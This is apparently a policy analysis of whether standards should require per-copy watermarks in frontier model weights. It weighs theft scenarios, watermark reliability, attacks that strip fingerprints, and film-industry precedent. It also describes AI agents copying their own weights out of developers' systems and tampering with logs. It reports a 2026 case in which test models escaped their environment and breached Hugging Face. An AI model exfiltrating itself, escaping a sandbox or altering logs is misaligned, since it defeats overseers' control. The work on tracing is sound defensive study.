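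**Recipients.** The developer's own logs don't cover a copy after it has been delivered to another company. If only one outside company has a copy and the developer can rule out its own servers, a mark adds nothing, because there is only one suspect. With several recipients, the developer can use the mark to decide which one to contact first. A careless recipient may want to find the source of the leak as much as the developer does, since it may not know that an intruder is in its network.

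If the recipient resells the model through a website, the developer could test it with the secret question-and-answer pairs of Nasery and colleagues. *KinGuard* (Xu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) instead trains the model on private stories about invented families, then tests whether a suspect model can continue them. This also works through an API, but if every copy has learned the same stories, the test shows only who owns the model, which an intrinsic fingerprint might show anyway.

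**Insiders.** An insider who publishes the weights also gives the developer a file to examine. The logs are often good evidence here, because few people have access and copying terabytes is conspicuous. A mark would help most if researchers kept their own copies, since the developer could then tell whose copy leaked. But RAND's SL3 measures would largely end that practice by having staff work through restricted interfaces. Better access control therefore leaves fewer separate copies to mark, so a mark can add less to the evidence from the logs.

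**Criminal groups.** A group that demands a ransom has to prove that it has the weights, most obviously by providing a sample of the file. The developer doesn't need a mark to recognise its model, because it can compare the sample with the original. But if every layer carries a payload, as Brown and colleagues intended, a large enough sample could reveal which server the group had reached. This would be most useful if the group had falsified that server's logs and was still inside the network. If the group instead sells the weights privately to one buyer, the developer may never see any of the file.

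**Competitors.** A rival company would probably keep the stolen file on its own servers and retrain the model before selling access to it. The developer might first have to gather evidence through the rival's API, perhaps with Kuditipudi and colleagues' method, and then persuade a court to order an inspection of the file. If the payload had survived the retraining, the developer could use it to trace the file to a particular server and period, which might expose an employee who later joined the rival. If the rival used the model only internally, the developer would have little reason to suspect anything.

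**State services.** An intelligence service can give a stolen model to its own hackers or analysts without selling access. The developer's best chance of examining that copy is a second leak, a defector or help from a friendly intelligence agency. By then the original logs may be gone, so a mark would be unusually valuable in the rare case where the developer could read it. It might show that the service stole the model through a cloud company whose servers also hold the developer's newer models.

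**AI agents.** An agent that copies its own or another model's weights out of a developer's systems needs a computer to run them on. If it rents one, the hosting company might notice and give the file to the developer. The payload would show where and roughly when the agent took the copy, and the developer could look up which agents had access to that server at the time. Developers can record an agent's commands in much more detail than an employee's working day, so the logs may already show which agent took the weights. An agent with enough control to change the logs is harder to trace, because it might be able to change the marks too.

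The urgent task would be to shut the copy down before the agent made more copies. The developer and the host would have to recognise the model, but they wouldn't need to know which server it came from, so an intrinsic fingerprint could be enough.

### Models imitated through their outputs

A competitor may not have to steal any weights. In distillation, a company sends many prompts to another company's model and trains its own model on the answers. In September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused six China-based firms of large-scale distillation of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

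A model produced this way need not carry a mark that the developer placed in the original's weights. Bin Adil and Aamir call distillation invisible to every method that compares weights. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026), which compares seven ways of tracing a model's ancestry, counts distilled models as unrelated because they inherit no weights. (Tang and colleagues put some "distilled" models in the related group, presumably because those models began as copies of the family's weights and then learned from another model's answers.)

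The same is true of most backdoor marks, because an imitator's model could learn the secret answers only if the imitator asked the secret questions or something close to them. An output watermark is more likely to leave a trace because it appears in ordinary answers.

The developer's customer records are more useful than a watermark against distillation, since they may show which accounts sent unusual numbers of prompts. Requiring developers to mark weights would not make it harder to copy a model this way, and distillation may be cheaper and less risky for a competitor than breaking in.

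### Incidents since 2025

The LLaMA and Mistral leaks became known because the files appeared online. Publicly confirmed thefts of a frontier model's weights since the start of 2025 are hard to find. This is only weak evidence that none has happened, because a victim might not have noticed the theft or might have kept it quiet.

A break-in in July 2026 gives some idea of how a theft by an AI agent might be discovered, although the agents in that case were after data rather than model weights. Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had breached its systems. The company had detected "a swarm of tens of thousands of automated actions", according to Business Standard's *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks*. The following week, OpenAI disclosed that its own models were responsible. They had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face to try to achieve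 the test's goal, according to TechCentral's *OpenAI says AI models went rogue during testing*.

The models were looking for solutions to a hacking benchmark, and the breach exposed internal datasets and user credentials, according to ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’*. A weight watermark wouldn't have helped find the source, because the evidence came from the agents' actions. The victim noticed unusual activity, and the developer's investigation then connected it to a test. If an agent had copied weights instead, its actions might have left similar evidence, and a mark would have been most useful if they hadn't.

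### A worked estimate

A per-copy mark gives the developer a new answer only if somebody examines the stolen copy, the mark is still readable, and the logs haven't already shown where the copy came from. As a formula:

chance of a new answer = chance that someone examines the copy × chance that the mark survives × chance that the logs don't already give the answer

Each probability is conditional on the earlier conditions holding. Nobody has measured these probabilities for frontier models, so the figures below are guesses that show how the calculation works. They assume that the developer can read the mark with whatever access it gets.

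| Case | Someone examines the copy | The mark survives | The logs don't give the answer | Chance of a new answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking recipient | 80% | 70% | 60% | About 34% |
| Leaking recipient that shares good logs | 80% | 70% | 10% | About 6% |
| State service that keeps the model private | 2% | 50% | 70% | 0.7% |
| State service, with an indestructible mark | 2% | 100% | 70% | 1.4% |

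Under these assumptions, a mark is 48 times as likely to provide a new answer about a leaking recipient as about a state service, almost entirely because someone is more likely to examine the leaked copy. Improving the watermark does little to change the odds of examination, and even a mark that nobody could remove would raise the figure for a state service to only 1.4%.

Good logs sharply reduce the value of a mark. If the recipient agreed in its contract to keep detailed records and share them, the chance of a new answer would fall from about 34% to about 6%. The mark would then serve mainly as a check on the logs, a use the formula doesn't count. That check could still matter to a developer that doesn't fully trust the recipient.

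A 0.7% chance of an answer may still be worth having. An answer about a state service might protect the developer's next model, while an answer about a careless customer might save one contract. For the mark to have the same expected value per theft in both cases, the answer about the state service would have to be worth 48 times as much. That is possible for a very dangerous model, and a developer that already marks its customers' copies would probably pay little extra to mark those on its own servers. But such a small chance would be a poor reason to spend less on keeping the state service out.

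### Deterrence

The estimate leaves out thefts that a mark would deter. A mark can deter only someone who believes that it will identify them and that they will suffer for it. Employees and business partners may well be deterred, even by a mark that is less reliable than they think, because they have jobs, contracts and reputations to lose. An anonymous criminal has less to fear from a mark that identifies a server, and a state service that never shows anyone its copy has almost nothing to fear. Announcing that copies carry marks could also prompt a careful thief to steal a colleague's copy so that suspicion falls on the colleague. Without evidence of how potential thieves respond, deterrence is a plausible extra benefit of marking the copies that employees and partners can reach, but a weak argument for marking against anyone else.

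## Whether a mark is reliable enough to be required

A marking requirement is of little use unless the marks still work after the weights are stolen. An assessor can easily confirm that a developer has marked its weights, but would also need evidence that the mark survives ordinary changes such as fine-tuning, quantisation and merging, withstands deliberate removal, almost never matches an unrelated model, is hard to forge, and doesn't harm the model.

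The evidence on watermark reliability is strongest for ordinary changes to a model and weakest for deliberate removal of the mark. Almost all of it comes from models with 13 billion parameters or fewer, far smaller than the ones a weight-security standard would cover.

### Ordinary changes

*LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues, 2025) reports some of the best results. It describes a method that spreads a mark across a whole subject domain, which in the main example is French, instead of storing it in a few secret answers. A secret key and the preceding words determine which tokens in the vocabulary are "green" and which are "red", and training makes the model slightly prefer green tokens when prompted in French. A second training goal keeps the model's behaviour in other domains close to the original.

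To look for the mark, the developer asks the suspect model 1,000 ordinary questions in French, joins the answers together and counts the green tokens. Leaving out some corrections for repeated text, the test is

z = (g − γ) ÷ √(γ(1 − γ) ÷ n),

where *g* is the share of green tokens in the answers, *γ* is the share expected by chance and *n* is the number of tokens. Suppose that *γ* is 50% and that further training has weakened the mark until only 51% of the tokens are green. In a single answer of 200 tokens, *z* is about 0.3, which is indistinguishable from chance. In 1,000 such answers, *z* is about 8.9, a score that chance would produce less than once in a billion billion tests. A very faint mark is therefore still readable if the developer can ask enough questions, and Gloaguen and colleagues put the price of 1,000 questions at roughly 20 cents.

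Researchers marked three models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, then fine-tuned them on several datasets, compressed them to four bits per weight, deleted up to half of the weights and changed the models' instructions. They detected the mark every time, in 25 ordinary situations and five designed to be especially hard on it. Each result rests on only five runs, which is compatible with a true failure rate as high as 45% in any one situation, although the same success in all the others makes a rate near that unlikely.

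The main tests leave out merging, and the evidence on merging is generally thinner than on fine-tuning.

Gloaguen and colleagues ran the same tests on the scheme that uses secret question-and-answer pairs, with up to 1,024 pairs per model. The scheme failed completely in 17 of 18 combinations of model and fine-tuning method. Its designers had reported that 77% of 1,024 pairs survived fine-tuning. The two teams may have differed in how they inserted the pairs, how hard they trained the models or where they set the threshold for a match. Both also had an interest in the outcome, since one was testing its own scheme and the other a rival's. An assessor would need results from a team with no scheme to promote.

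The French mark shows whose model it is. A developer could presumably give each copy its own key, but it would have to train every copy separately, and Gloaguen and colleagues didn't test whether they could tell such copies apart. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *EmbTracker*, tested a per-copy mark in federated training, in which several organisations improve a shared model without pooling their data and each receives a working copy. A central server gives every copy a different backdoor mark. They report identifying the right recipient nearly 100% of the time, and that the marks were highly resistant to fine-tuning, pruning and quantisation. Together with the forensic mark of Brown and colleagues, which survived light fine-tuning, this is reasonable evidence that a per-copy mark can survive the changes an honest user would make.

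### Deliberate removal

Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025), in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, tested ten fingerprinting schemes against a thief who has the weights and sells access to the model. The thief knows how the scheme works but not the developer's secret, and has no other model of the same quality. The developer can only send questions to the stolen model. The models tested came from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families and had about 1 or 8 billion parameters.

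| Scheme | Share of the developer's test questions that failed |
|---|---|
| Eight schemes, including the secret-pair scheme | 100% |
| EditMF, which teaches the model invented facts | 94% |
| An early version of the domain mark, on health questions | 65% |

Nasery is the lead author of both the secret-pair scheme and this paper, which showed how to defeat it. In most cases the thief's model kept at least 90% of its score on four standard tests, and often more than 95%, so paying customers might not notice any difference.

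The abstract claims complete success against all ten schemes, which overstates the results for the last two. Some of the other figures depend on how strictly the developer compares answers. When Nasery and colleagues compared answers more leniently, the failure rate for one of the eight schemes was about 90%. For EditMF, allowing four rewordings of each question lowered the failure rate on a Llama model to about 70%.

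Despite the 65% figure, a developer who asked 100 questions could still recognise its own stolen model. The stolen model would be expected to give strong evidence of the mark on 35 of them, while an unmarked model would give evidence that strong on about one. Nasery and colleagues acknowledge that more questions would help the developer, and they consider this scheme more secure than schemes that rely on memorised answers.

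Using intrinsic fingerprints instead of inserted marks wouldn't solve the problem. Two of the ten schemes insert nothing and look for questions that the model already answers in a distinctive way, and both failed completely.

The experiments also don't cover marks that the developer reads directly from the weights, such as Brown and colleagues' forensic mark. Nasery and colleagues leave attacks on those marks to future work. They may be harder to remove than marks that developers detect by asking the model questions, but an assessor couldn't assume that they are.

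#### A scheme for thieves who control the answers

Xiong, Wu and colleagues, in *iSeal*, a paper for the AAAI-26 conference, deal with the risk that a thief passes on a question and answer that the developer revealed in court, so that others can use them to weaken the mark in their own copies. The scheme works as follows:

1. A registration authority picks a random key and uses it to set up an encoder, which turns ordinary text into coded text.
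2. The developer trains its model to turn the coded text back into the original, with extra symbols that allow a damaged answer to be repaired.
3. In a dispute, a judge sends the suspect service a coded text that nobody has used before and checks whether the answer is similar enough to the original.

The answer doesn't have to match exactly, and a thief who has seen one coded text can't work out the others. Xiong and colleagues report that the check succeeded every time on 12 models with up to 13 billion parameters, against more than ten attacks. Two older schemes often failed under the same attacks.

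Xiong and colleagues chose the attacks themselves, and Nasery and colleagues didn't include iSeal among their ten schemes. The coded texts don't look like anything a customer would type, whereas Nasery and colleagues recommend questions that a service can't distinguish from ordinary ones. The main iSeal tests don't measure how easily a service would notice the coded texts. The perfect score is encouraging, but an outside team would have to try to break iSeal before a standard could rely on it.

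#### Thieves with large budgets

*Hashed Watermark as a Filter* (Yao, Song and Jin, also AAAI-26) assumes that the thief has limited computing power, on the reasoning that anyone with more could train a new model instead of stealing one. This is sensible for a small company that has copied a model, but it doesn't hold for RAND's strongest class of attacker. An operation with a budget of up to $1 billion could pay the reported cost of training GPT-4 several times over. A state may still want the stolen model because it lacks the developer's research or wants to save time, and it could then spend heavily on removing a mark.

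A standard could require developers to show that their marks survive a stated list of changes, but the evidence doesn't support a requirement that marks survive every attacker at SL4 or SL5. This limitation matters less for careless recipients and for insiders who publish a file in a hurry, because they may not seriously try to remove the mark.

### False matches

Suppose that a developer scans two million public models (a round figure for illustration) with a test that wrongly matches one unrelated model in a million. It should expect

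2,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 2 false matches.

The chance of at least one false match is about 86%. If the collection also contains one stolen copy and the test finds it, only one of the three expected matches is right.

Per-copy marks make the problem worse if the developer checks every model against every copy's payload. With 1,000 marked copies, the scan requires two billion comparisons, and the same error rate would produce about 2,000 false matches. A developer could avoid this by first checking for one mark that all its copies share, then reading the payload only where it finds that mark. It could also compare the weights of any public file with its own before accusing anyone. If this comparison wrongly confirmed one innocent model in 1,000, and its errors were independent of the watermark check's, the expected number of false accusations in the original scan would fall from 2 to 0.002.

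It is harder to show that the error rate is one in a million. To establish that by experiment with 95% confidence, a developer would have to test about three million unrelated models without a false match, which is more models than there are in the scan. Published tests typically use dozens or hundreds. The rate therefore has to be calculated, which is possible for a mark with a random secret key.

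In NeuralMark, a watermarking method by Yao and colleagues, each mark has 256 bits, and an unrelated model should agree with about half of them by chance. The developer claims a match only if at least 227 agree. The probability that a given false key reaches this threshold is below 1 in 2¹²⁸, or about 3 in 10³⁹, so even two billion comparisons would almost certainly produce no false matches. An assessor could look for mistakes in the calculation by trying millions of random keys on a few unmarked models, which is far easier than finding millions of models.

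Other measures of accuracy are easy to mistake for a false-match rate. *EverTracer*, the scheme in which a model memorises chosen texts, recognised 97 to 100% of those texts with a threshold that wrongly flagged no more than 5% of other texts. That 5% is the error rate for a single text, not the share of unmarked models that would be wrongly identified as marked. With 100 texts, an unmarked model should appear to have memorised about five, compared with at least 97 for a marked model. But this assumes that the errors are independent. The texts in the experiments came from two public collections of news, and if a company had trained its own model on the same collection, many texts might be wrongly flagged at once.

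*Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (Wu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that inserts nothing into the model. The developer adds text to multiple-choice questions so that its model changes to an answer it would normally reject, then checks whether a suspect model changes in the same way. The paper uses another measure of reliability, AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen descendant of the original gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unrelated model, with ties counting as half. The average AUC across four families of models was 0.9861. Three families had a perfect 1.0, so the fourth must have had about 0.944, which means that an unrelated model ranked above a real descendant in roughly one comparison in 18. This may be good enough for choosing which services to investigate, but the error rate is far above one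 in a million.

A standard might reasonably set a lower threshold for starting an inquiry than for publicly accusing a business. Looking into a wrong match takes only some of a security team's time, but a public accusation may harm an innocent business.

### Forged claims

With some marks, a stranger can later invent a secret key that appears to fit someone else's model. In Yao and colleagues' tests on a small image-recognition network, forged keys passed the check for Uchida and colleagues' 2017 watermark with a perfect score, without any change to the model.

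NeuralMark prevents this by deriving the mark from the key with a hash function, a calculation whose result is easy to check but practically impossible to reverse. The mark then determines which weights carry it. The software repeats the mark's bits along the list of weights and keeps only the weights that line up with a 1. By default, it does this four times. Even a slight change to the key unpredictably changes both the mark and the choice of weights, so a forger can't adjust a false key step by step until it fits.

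Forged NeuralMark keys matched only about 49% of the bits, which is what guessing would give. But Yao and colleagues tried just ten random forgeries, because they considered a more directed search infeasible. The mathematical argument is therefore better evidence than the experiment.

Yao and colleagues also tested writing a new mark over the original. In one test, all of NeuralMark's bits remained readable, while the 2017 watermark's fell to about 54%. In a harsher test, NeuralMark's also fell to about 51%, but the network's accuracy dropped from about 94% to 75%, so the attack would have destroyed much of the network's value to a thief. The main attack tests used image networks. The only language models were two sizes of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, which they used to check that the mark did no harm.

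*Invariant-based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a way to settle ownership when a thief adds a second mark to a stolen model and both parties claim it. Each party must produce an unmarked original and a copy that contains only their own mark. Only the real owner can do this, because every version the thief has still contains the owner's mark. The test fails if the thief can remove that mark, so a mark that is easier to remove also gives less protection against forged claims.

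Intrinsic fingerprints can be open to forgery too. *SELF* (2025) reports an attack on HuRef, a method that turns features of a model's weights into a picture. The attack made two unrelated models, Qwen1.5-7B and Llama2-7B, look closely related without altering either of them.

A false claim of ownership is probably not a serious danger to a frontier developer. Gloaguen and colleagues point out that proving ownership usually takes other evidence, such as training-data records, computing logs or electricity bills, and a frontier developer would have plenty of all three. A false accusation against a recipient is more worrying, because NeuralMark's hash function doesn't stop a developer from writing that recipient's payload into another copy. An independent party could assign the payloads and keep the list, as the registration authority does for keys in iSeal, but that party would need strong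 security of its own.

### Harm to the model

The results below are average scores on standard tests, eight for the domain mark and the SuperGLUE collection of language tasks for iSeal.

| Mark | Model | Without the mark | With the mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain mark, Gloaguen and colleagues | Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 42% | 42% |
| Domain mark, Gloaguen and colleagues | Qwen 2.5, 3 billion | 58% | 58% |
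| Domain mark, Gloaguen and colleagues | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 63% | 62% |
| iSeal, Xiong and colleagues | Llama 2, 7 billion | 59% | 56% |
| iSeal, Xiong and colleagues | Llama 2, 13 billion | 60% | 59% |
| iSeal, Xiong and colleagues | Mistral, 7 billion | 64% | 55% |
| iSeal, Xiong and colleagues | Amber, 7 billion | 54% | 53% |

Mistral's score fell by nine points, which seems too large a loss to call minimal, as Xiong and colleagues do. They also suggest that larger models lose less, because the mark changes a smaller share of their weights. The two Llama 2 results fit that explanation, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

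Average scores can also hide losses on particular tests. The smallest model with the domain mark dropped from 37% to 31% on a programming test. Gloaguen and colleagues attribute this to the general fragility of small models under further training. On the French test, where the mark is active, the three models lost one to three points. Zhao and colleagues report that their per-copy marks typically changed performance by no more than 1 or 2%. The secret-pair scheme used 24,576 pairs without a significant loss in performance.

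A good mark therefore seems to reduce performance on ordinary tasks only slightly. But the standard tests don't show whether marking affects how a model responds to dangerous requests, so a developer would have to check that separately. If every copy has been trained on a different mark, the developer would also need evidence that safety tests of one copy apply to the others.

### What marking costs in security

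A backdoor mark is hidden behaviour that the developer plants on purpose, and attackers may try to plant the same kind of behaviour by poisoning training data. A security team searching a model for hidden behaviour might mistake the developer's mark for an attack, or dismiss a real backdoor as one of the developer's marks. The developer could give the team a register of the secret questions, but then more people would know them. Marks that the developer writes directly into the weights mostly avoid this problem, since they aren't meant to change any answers.

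Per-copy marks also complicate the check that nobody has tampered with a file, because one signed record no longer covers every copy. In the earlier example, where the developer re-marks the copies on 20 servers every week, two years would produce 2,080 signed records. Computers can easily handle that many, but re-marking requires software that is allowed to alter the weights and have the result signed. An intruder who took over that software could insert a backdoor into the weights and get a valid signature for the altered file.

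The developer can reduce this risk by keeping an unmarked original offline. In a scheme like Brown and colleagues', the same key and payload always produce the same mark, so a separate computer could rebuild the marked file from the original and compare it with the existing one. The comparison would reveal any other change. This is harder for marks that the developer inserts by training, because a repeated training run may not produce exactly the same weights.

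The marking key and the list of recipients would be valuable to a thief. The key would let the thief check whether an attempt to remove the mark had worked. With both, the thief could replace one recipient's payload with another's and send investigators to the wrong company. The list would also show an intruder where all the copies are, including those in less secure places. It makes sense to store both away from the weights, so that someone who breaks into a server and copies the model doesn't get them too. Frequent re-marking makes that separation harder, because the marking software needs at least part of the secret each time it runs.

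### How to audit a secret mark

Outsiders can't assess a scheme that the developer keeps entirely secret, but a published scheme gives attackers something to study. Cryptographers usually publish the method and keep only the key secret, and Nasery and colleagues likewise assumed that the thief knows the method but not the key. Under that assumption, most of the published schemes failed. The domain mark is also not fully safe to publish in detail because, as Gloaguen and colleagues acknowledge, it depends partly on the thief not knowing which domain the developer chose.

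Independent testing under confidentiality is a possible answer. A laboratory could run a blind test on the developer's premises:

1. The developer marks a set of test copies with keys that it uses for nothing else.
2. The laboratory fine-tunes, quantises, prunes or merges the copies according to an agreed list, and adds some unmarked models.
3. A separate team tries to remove the marks from some of the copies.
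4. The developer receives the models in random order and has to say which copy each came from, or that it carries no mark.

If the developer correctly identified 59 altered copies out of 59, the laboratory could be 95% confident that the method works at least 95% of the time on changes of that kind. Showing 90% reliability with the same confidence would take 29 out of 29. The unmarked models would reveal whether the developer claimed matches too readily, but scanning millions of files requires a much lower rate of false matches, which would still have to be established by calculation and trials with random keys.

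Fine-tuning dozens of copies of a frontier model would be very expensive. The laboratory could run most of the trials on a smaller model of the same design and a few on the full-size one, but it would have to assume that the mark behaves similarly in both. It would also have to repeat the removal tests as attacks improved, because a pass means only that one team failed to remove the mark with the methods it had at the time.

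The published result could list the changes and the success rates without describing the scheme. More people could leak the method, because the laboratory's staff would learn how it works. But the staff would never need the keys for the copies in use, so a leak from the laboratory wouldn't by itself let a thief read or forge those marks.

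## Where a marking requirement could sit in a standard

The drafters of a standard don't have to choose between demanding marks in every copy of a model and ignoring them altogether. They have at least five options:

1. Leave marking out.
2. List it as an optional control, as NIST does with SI-20.
3. Require it only for copies that leave the developer's custody.
4. Require it for every copy from a given security level up.
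5. Put it under incident response, where it earns no credit towards a security level.

The designs differ in how much risk they reduce, what they cost, how easily an assessor can check them, and how likely they are to make a developer look safer than it is. The closest precedent is in the film industry, which has included watermarks in a security specification since 2013.

### The film industry's specification

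MovieLabs, a technology organisation whose members are film studios, publishes the *Specification for Enhanced Content Protection*. MovieLabs' *Distribution Technology* page lists version 1.4, from August 2024, as the current edition. The only change MovieLabs (2024) described when announcing this version was extra guidance on the practices of companies that run video services.

The watermarking rules described here come from version 1.2, in which MovieLabs (2018) covers three areas: the software that encrypts films, the devices that play them, and the whole system from end to end. The encryption has to be at least as strong as AES-128, a widely used cipher, and playback devices need an isolated area for sensitive operations, with secrets built into the hardware. Forensic watermarking comes under the whole system, with three conditions:

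- The system can mark the video, on the server or the viewer's device, so that investigators can recover the information they need to deal with a breach.
- The mark survives attempts to corrupt it, including by people who combine several copies, as long as the film is still watchable.
- The system inserts a valid mark during playback even if an attacker has control of the device and its secrets.

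MovieLabs also wants a third party to test how robust the marks are. It listed watermark testing as one of the three main areas updated in version 1.2, so it was still revising its testing rules five years after it first asked for marks.

Copyright and Technology's *MovieLabs Releases Best Practices for Video Content Protection* (2013) described the first edition as far too general for engineers to build from. But the article also said that under the older approach, a licensing body could take several years to write full technical specifications, by which time the technology risked being obsolete. A standard for weights faces the same trade-off. If it named a particular watermark, researchers might break that watermark before assessors had learned to test it, so it makes more sense to specify what a mark must survive.

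MovieLabs says the system "shall" meet its three conditions, but the document is only a guide. Each studio decides independently what to require of the companies that distribute its films, so contracts make the specification binding. People who see watermarking as a licensing tool can therefore cite it as a precedent too. The specification concerns distribution, so it also says little about the copies a studio keeps for itself.

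#### What the marks are for

*Forensic Watermarking for UHD Video* (2015), a set of conference slides, presents encryption as a way to prevent piracy and watermarking as a complementary way to deter it. Encryption can't prevent all piracy because a viewer has to see the picture, and MovieLabs accepts that nobody can ultimately stop a person from filming a screen. Weights have a similar weak point, since a chip normally has to decrypt them before computing with them.

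Marks also help the industry repair its defences. MovieLabs (2020) describes a "hack one, hack all" problem, in which a method that breaks the protection on one device works on many others. Next TV's *Vital Content Technology Finally Making Its Public ‘Mark* quotes an expert who says a watermark can help identify the make, model and software that an attacker compromised. The supplier can then replace the faulty software or revoke the device. Brown and colleagues want to use marks in weights similarly, to find the server that a thief reached.

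MovieLabs says its industry partners have widely implemented the specification, which suggests that a marking requirement can be practical. But adoption isn't evidence that tracing reduced leaks, and the announcement includes no leak figures. Even if leaks fell, it would be hard to attribute the drop to watermarks, because the specification combines them with better encryption and more secure hardware.

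### Where the comparison with films fails

A film pirate usually needs an audience. The Broadcast Bridge's *TV Piracy Update 2025* describes how investigators look for streams that appear illegal, then extract the watermark to find the source. But someone who steals weights can use them in private, leaving investigators nothing to extract a mark from. The comparison works better for a business partner that resells a model, since television pirates are also sometimes paying subscribers.

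Marks in films are also hard to remove. According to The Register (2013), the studios reasoned that a pirate would have to obtain many copies, compare them and remove the differences, and could be sure of staying anonymous only after spoiling the picture. That would defeat the purpose of pirating a film in 4K. A thief may be able to evade a model's mark more easily, as the attacks by Nasery and colleagues suggest.

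Weights are easier to mark than films in one respect. A developer with ten recipients can make a separate marked file for each, and it can do so before delivery without giving anyone else the marking software. A streaming service may have millions of viewers and can't make a file for each. Instead, it can use A/B watermarking, which stores two slightly different versions of each short segment, A and B, and sends each viewer a different sequence of them. A two-hour film cut into ten-second segments has 720 segments, and 28 are enough to give about 268 million viewers different sequences. The service can use the rest to correct errors and to catch viewers who combine their copies. DASH-IF, an industry group for internet video, points out that this method takes cooperation between several parties, such as those that encode, package and deliver the video.

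### Who receives weights and who receives only access

A rule about custody matters only if developers let copies of their weights out. Outside evaluators, who test models for dangerous abilities and other problems, are one group that might receive them. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a paper for the British defence institute RUSI, examine what these evaluators need and what could go wrong. They drew on three workshops and on consultations with individual experts, 39 people in all, and on three existing levels of access:

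| Level | What the evaluator can do | Access to weights |
|---|---|---|
| AL1, "black-box" | Send prompts and read answers, with basic documentation | None |
| AL2, "grey-box" | See some internal information, such as token probabilities, and perhaps fine-tune the model | Partial access to the model's internals |
| AL3, "white-box" | Inspect the weights, the model's internal activity and its training data | Full |

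They rate the risk of model theft as high when an evaluator can read the model's internals and medium when it can only send prompts. Prompt-only access still carries some risk because an evaluator, or someone with its password, could use the answers for distillation.

Even at AL3, the developer doesn't have to hand over a copy of the weights. Hurel and colleagues recommend defences against theft that include secure enclaves and "no-export environments", which are meant to let evaluators work with the weights without taking them away. If the developer runs such an environment, it keeps custody of the weights while the evaluator has full access. This protects the weights much better than marking a copy and sending it out, so a standard should encourage this arrangement wherever it allows a proper evaluation.

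The same list includes logging evaluators' sessions, screening their staff and watermarking the model's outputs, but not marking the weights. It also includes contract clauses requiring evaluators to destroy data. A per-copy mark would be a useful addition to such a clause, because a developer can't easily confirm that an evaluator has deleted every copy of a file. If a marked copy turned up later, the developer would know which evaluator to investigate.

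One of the paper's examples is the LLaMA leak. Letting people use the model without giving them its weights could have prevented the leak, while marking each copy could only have narrowed the list of suspects.

The paper covers evaluation companies and independent researchers but not regulators or law enforcement, and it doesn't discuss cloud companies as holders of weights. It mentions evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research but doesn't report whether any of them holds a frontier model's weights, so it doesn't show how many copies a custody rule would cover. Hurel and colleagues also found no shared international standard for outside access and describe decisions about it as ad hoc.

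Cloud hosting makes the definition of "custody" important. If a developer rents chips in another company's building, its weights are outside its premises, but it may still control the encryption keys and the software. A rule based on who owns the building would cover every rented server, which could be nearly every copy. A better test is whether an outside party could make a readable copy without the developer being able to block it. That test would cover a bank that runs the model on its own servers. It would exempt a cloud company only if technical barriers prevented the company's own staff from making such a copy.

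### Comparing the five designs

**Leaving marking out** of the standard costs nothing and can't give anyone false assurance. It is compatible with both the prevention view and the licensing view, since developers could still mark copies voluntarily or under a contract. The objection is that a leak from a customer or evaluator can harm people outside the contract, and a developer that hasn't marked its copies may be unable to tell which one leaked.

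**An optional control** would be easy to write because NIST's SI-20 already supplies the wording. Its text, as Open Security Architecture reproduces it, has a blank for the systems in which an organisation embeds data, and an overlay could suggest filling it with "copies of frontier model weights". But one watermark shared by every copy would satisfy the control, so a developer could advertise compliance without being able to trace a leak. Holders of all three views could accept an optional control, though supporters of tracing would probably consider it too weak.

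**A custody rule** would put marks where they are most likely to help. By the earlier estimate, a mark has about a 34% chance of providing a new answer when a recipient leaks the weights, and a 0.7% chance when a state service steals them. If these two kinds of theft were equally common, and the state always stole from the developer's own servers, marks on outside copies would provide 98% of the new answers. The true share would be lower, because insiders and criminals also steal from developers' own servers.

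An assessor could check coverage by comparing the developer's delivery records with its list of marks. The main danger is that a developer might share weights more freely because it expected to trace any leak. Supporters of tracing could accept the rule as a minimum. The rule should also suit many people who see marks as a licensing tool, although some would object that contracts already serve that purpose.

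**Requiring a mark in every copy from a given security level up** would add some protection against insiders and criminal groups, but drafters would have trouble choosing the level. RAND's method of matching measures to attack vectors doesn't help them choose, because a mark doesn't block any attack vector. Starting at SL5 would cover the most valuable models, but the rule would then be aimed mainly at the thieves least likely to let anyone examine a copy. Starting at SL3 would cover thieves whom a mark could more often help to trace, but more developers would bear the cost.

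The burden needn't be extreme. In the SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues, large transfers between enclaves already travel on physical media. A developer could mark a copy while preparing the disk, so the receiving enclave wouldn't need any marking software. The mark would identify the enclave a stolen copy came from, but probably only supporters of tracing would think this enough to justify a general requirement. Such a requirement would also carry the greatest risk of false assurance, because a security level would require marks that do nothing to provide the security it represents.

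**An incident-response requirement** could specify a result: the developer must be able to identify which copy leaked. An assessor could test this by giving the response team an altered copy and timing how long it takes to name the source. A developer with only one copy might pass without a mark. The requirement would have to come under incident preparation, because nobody can mark a copy after it has been stolen. Supporters of prevention could accept it more easily than a protection requirement because it earns no credit, though it would still take some of the security team's time.

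The table summarises these judgements.

| Design | Risk reduced | Cost | Ease of assessment | Danger of false assurance | Views that could accept it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave marking out | None | None | Nothing to check | None | Prevention, licensing |
| Optional control | Little, unless many developers adopt it | Low | Depends on what the developer chose | Moderate | All three, tracing reluctantly |
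| Copies leaving custody | Mainly leaks by recipients | Low to moderate | Coverage is easy to check, reliability harder | Moderate | Tracing, much of licensing |
| Every copy from a given level | Recipients, plus some insiders and criminals | Highest | Hardest | High | Tracing |
| Incident response, no credit | Depends on which copies it covers | Moderate | A drill can test it | Low | Tracing, perhaps the other two |

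The drafters can combine the custody rule with the refusal of credit. The combination would cover the copies that marks are most likely to help trace, impose fairly little burden, and largely answer the false-assurance objection. Supporters of prevention might still consider it a small distraction.

### A sample control

The following control is an illustration of that combination. No standards body has proposed it, and its numbers are placeholders.

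1. Scope: The developer marks every copy of a frontier model's weights before the copy leaves its custody.
2. Identifier: Each copy carries a random identifier that no other copy shares.
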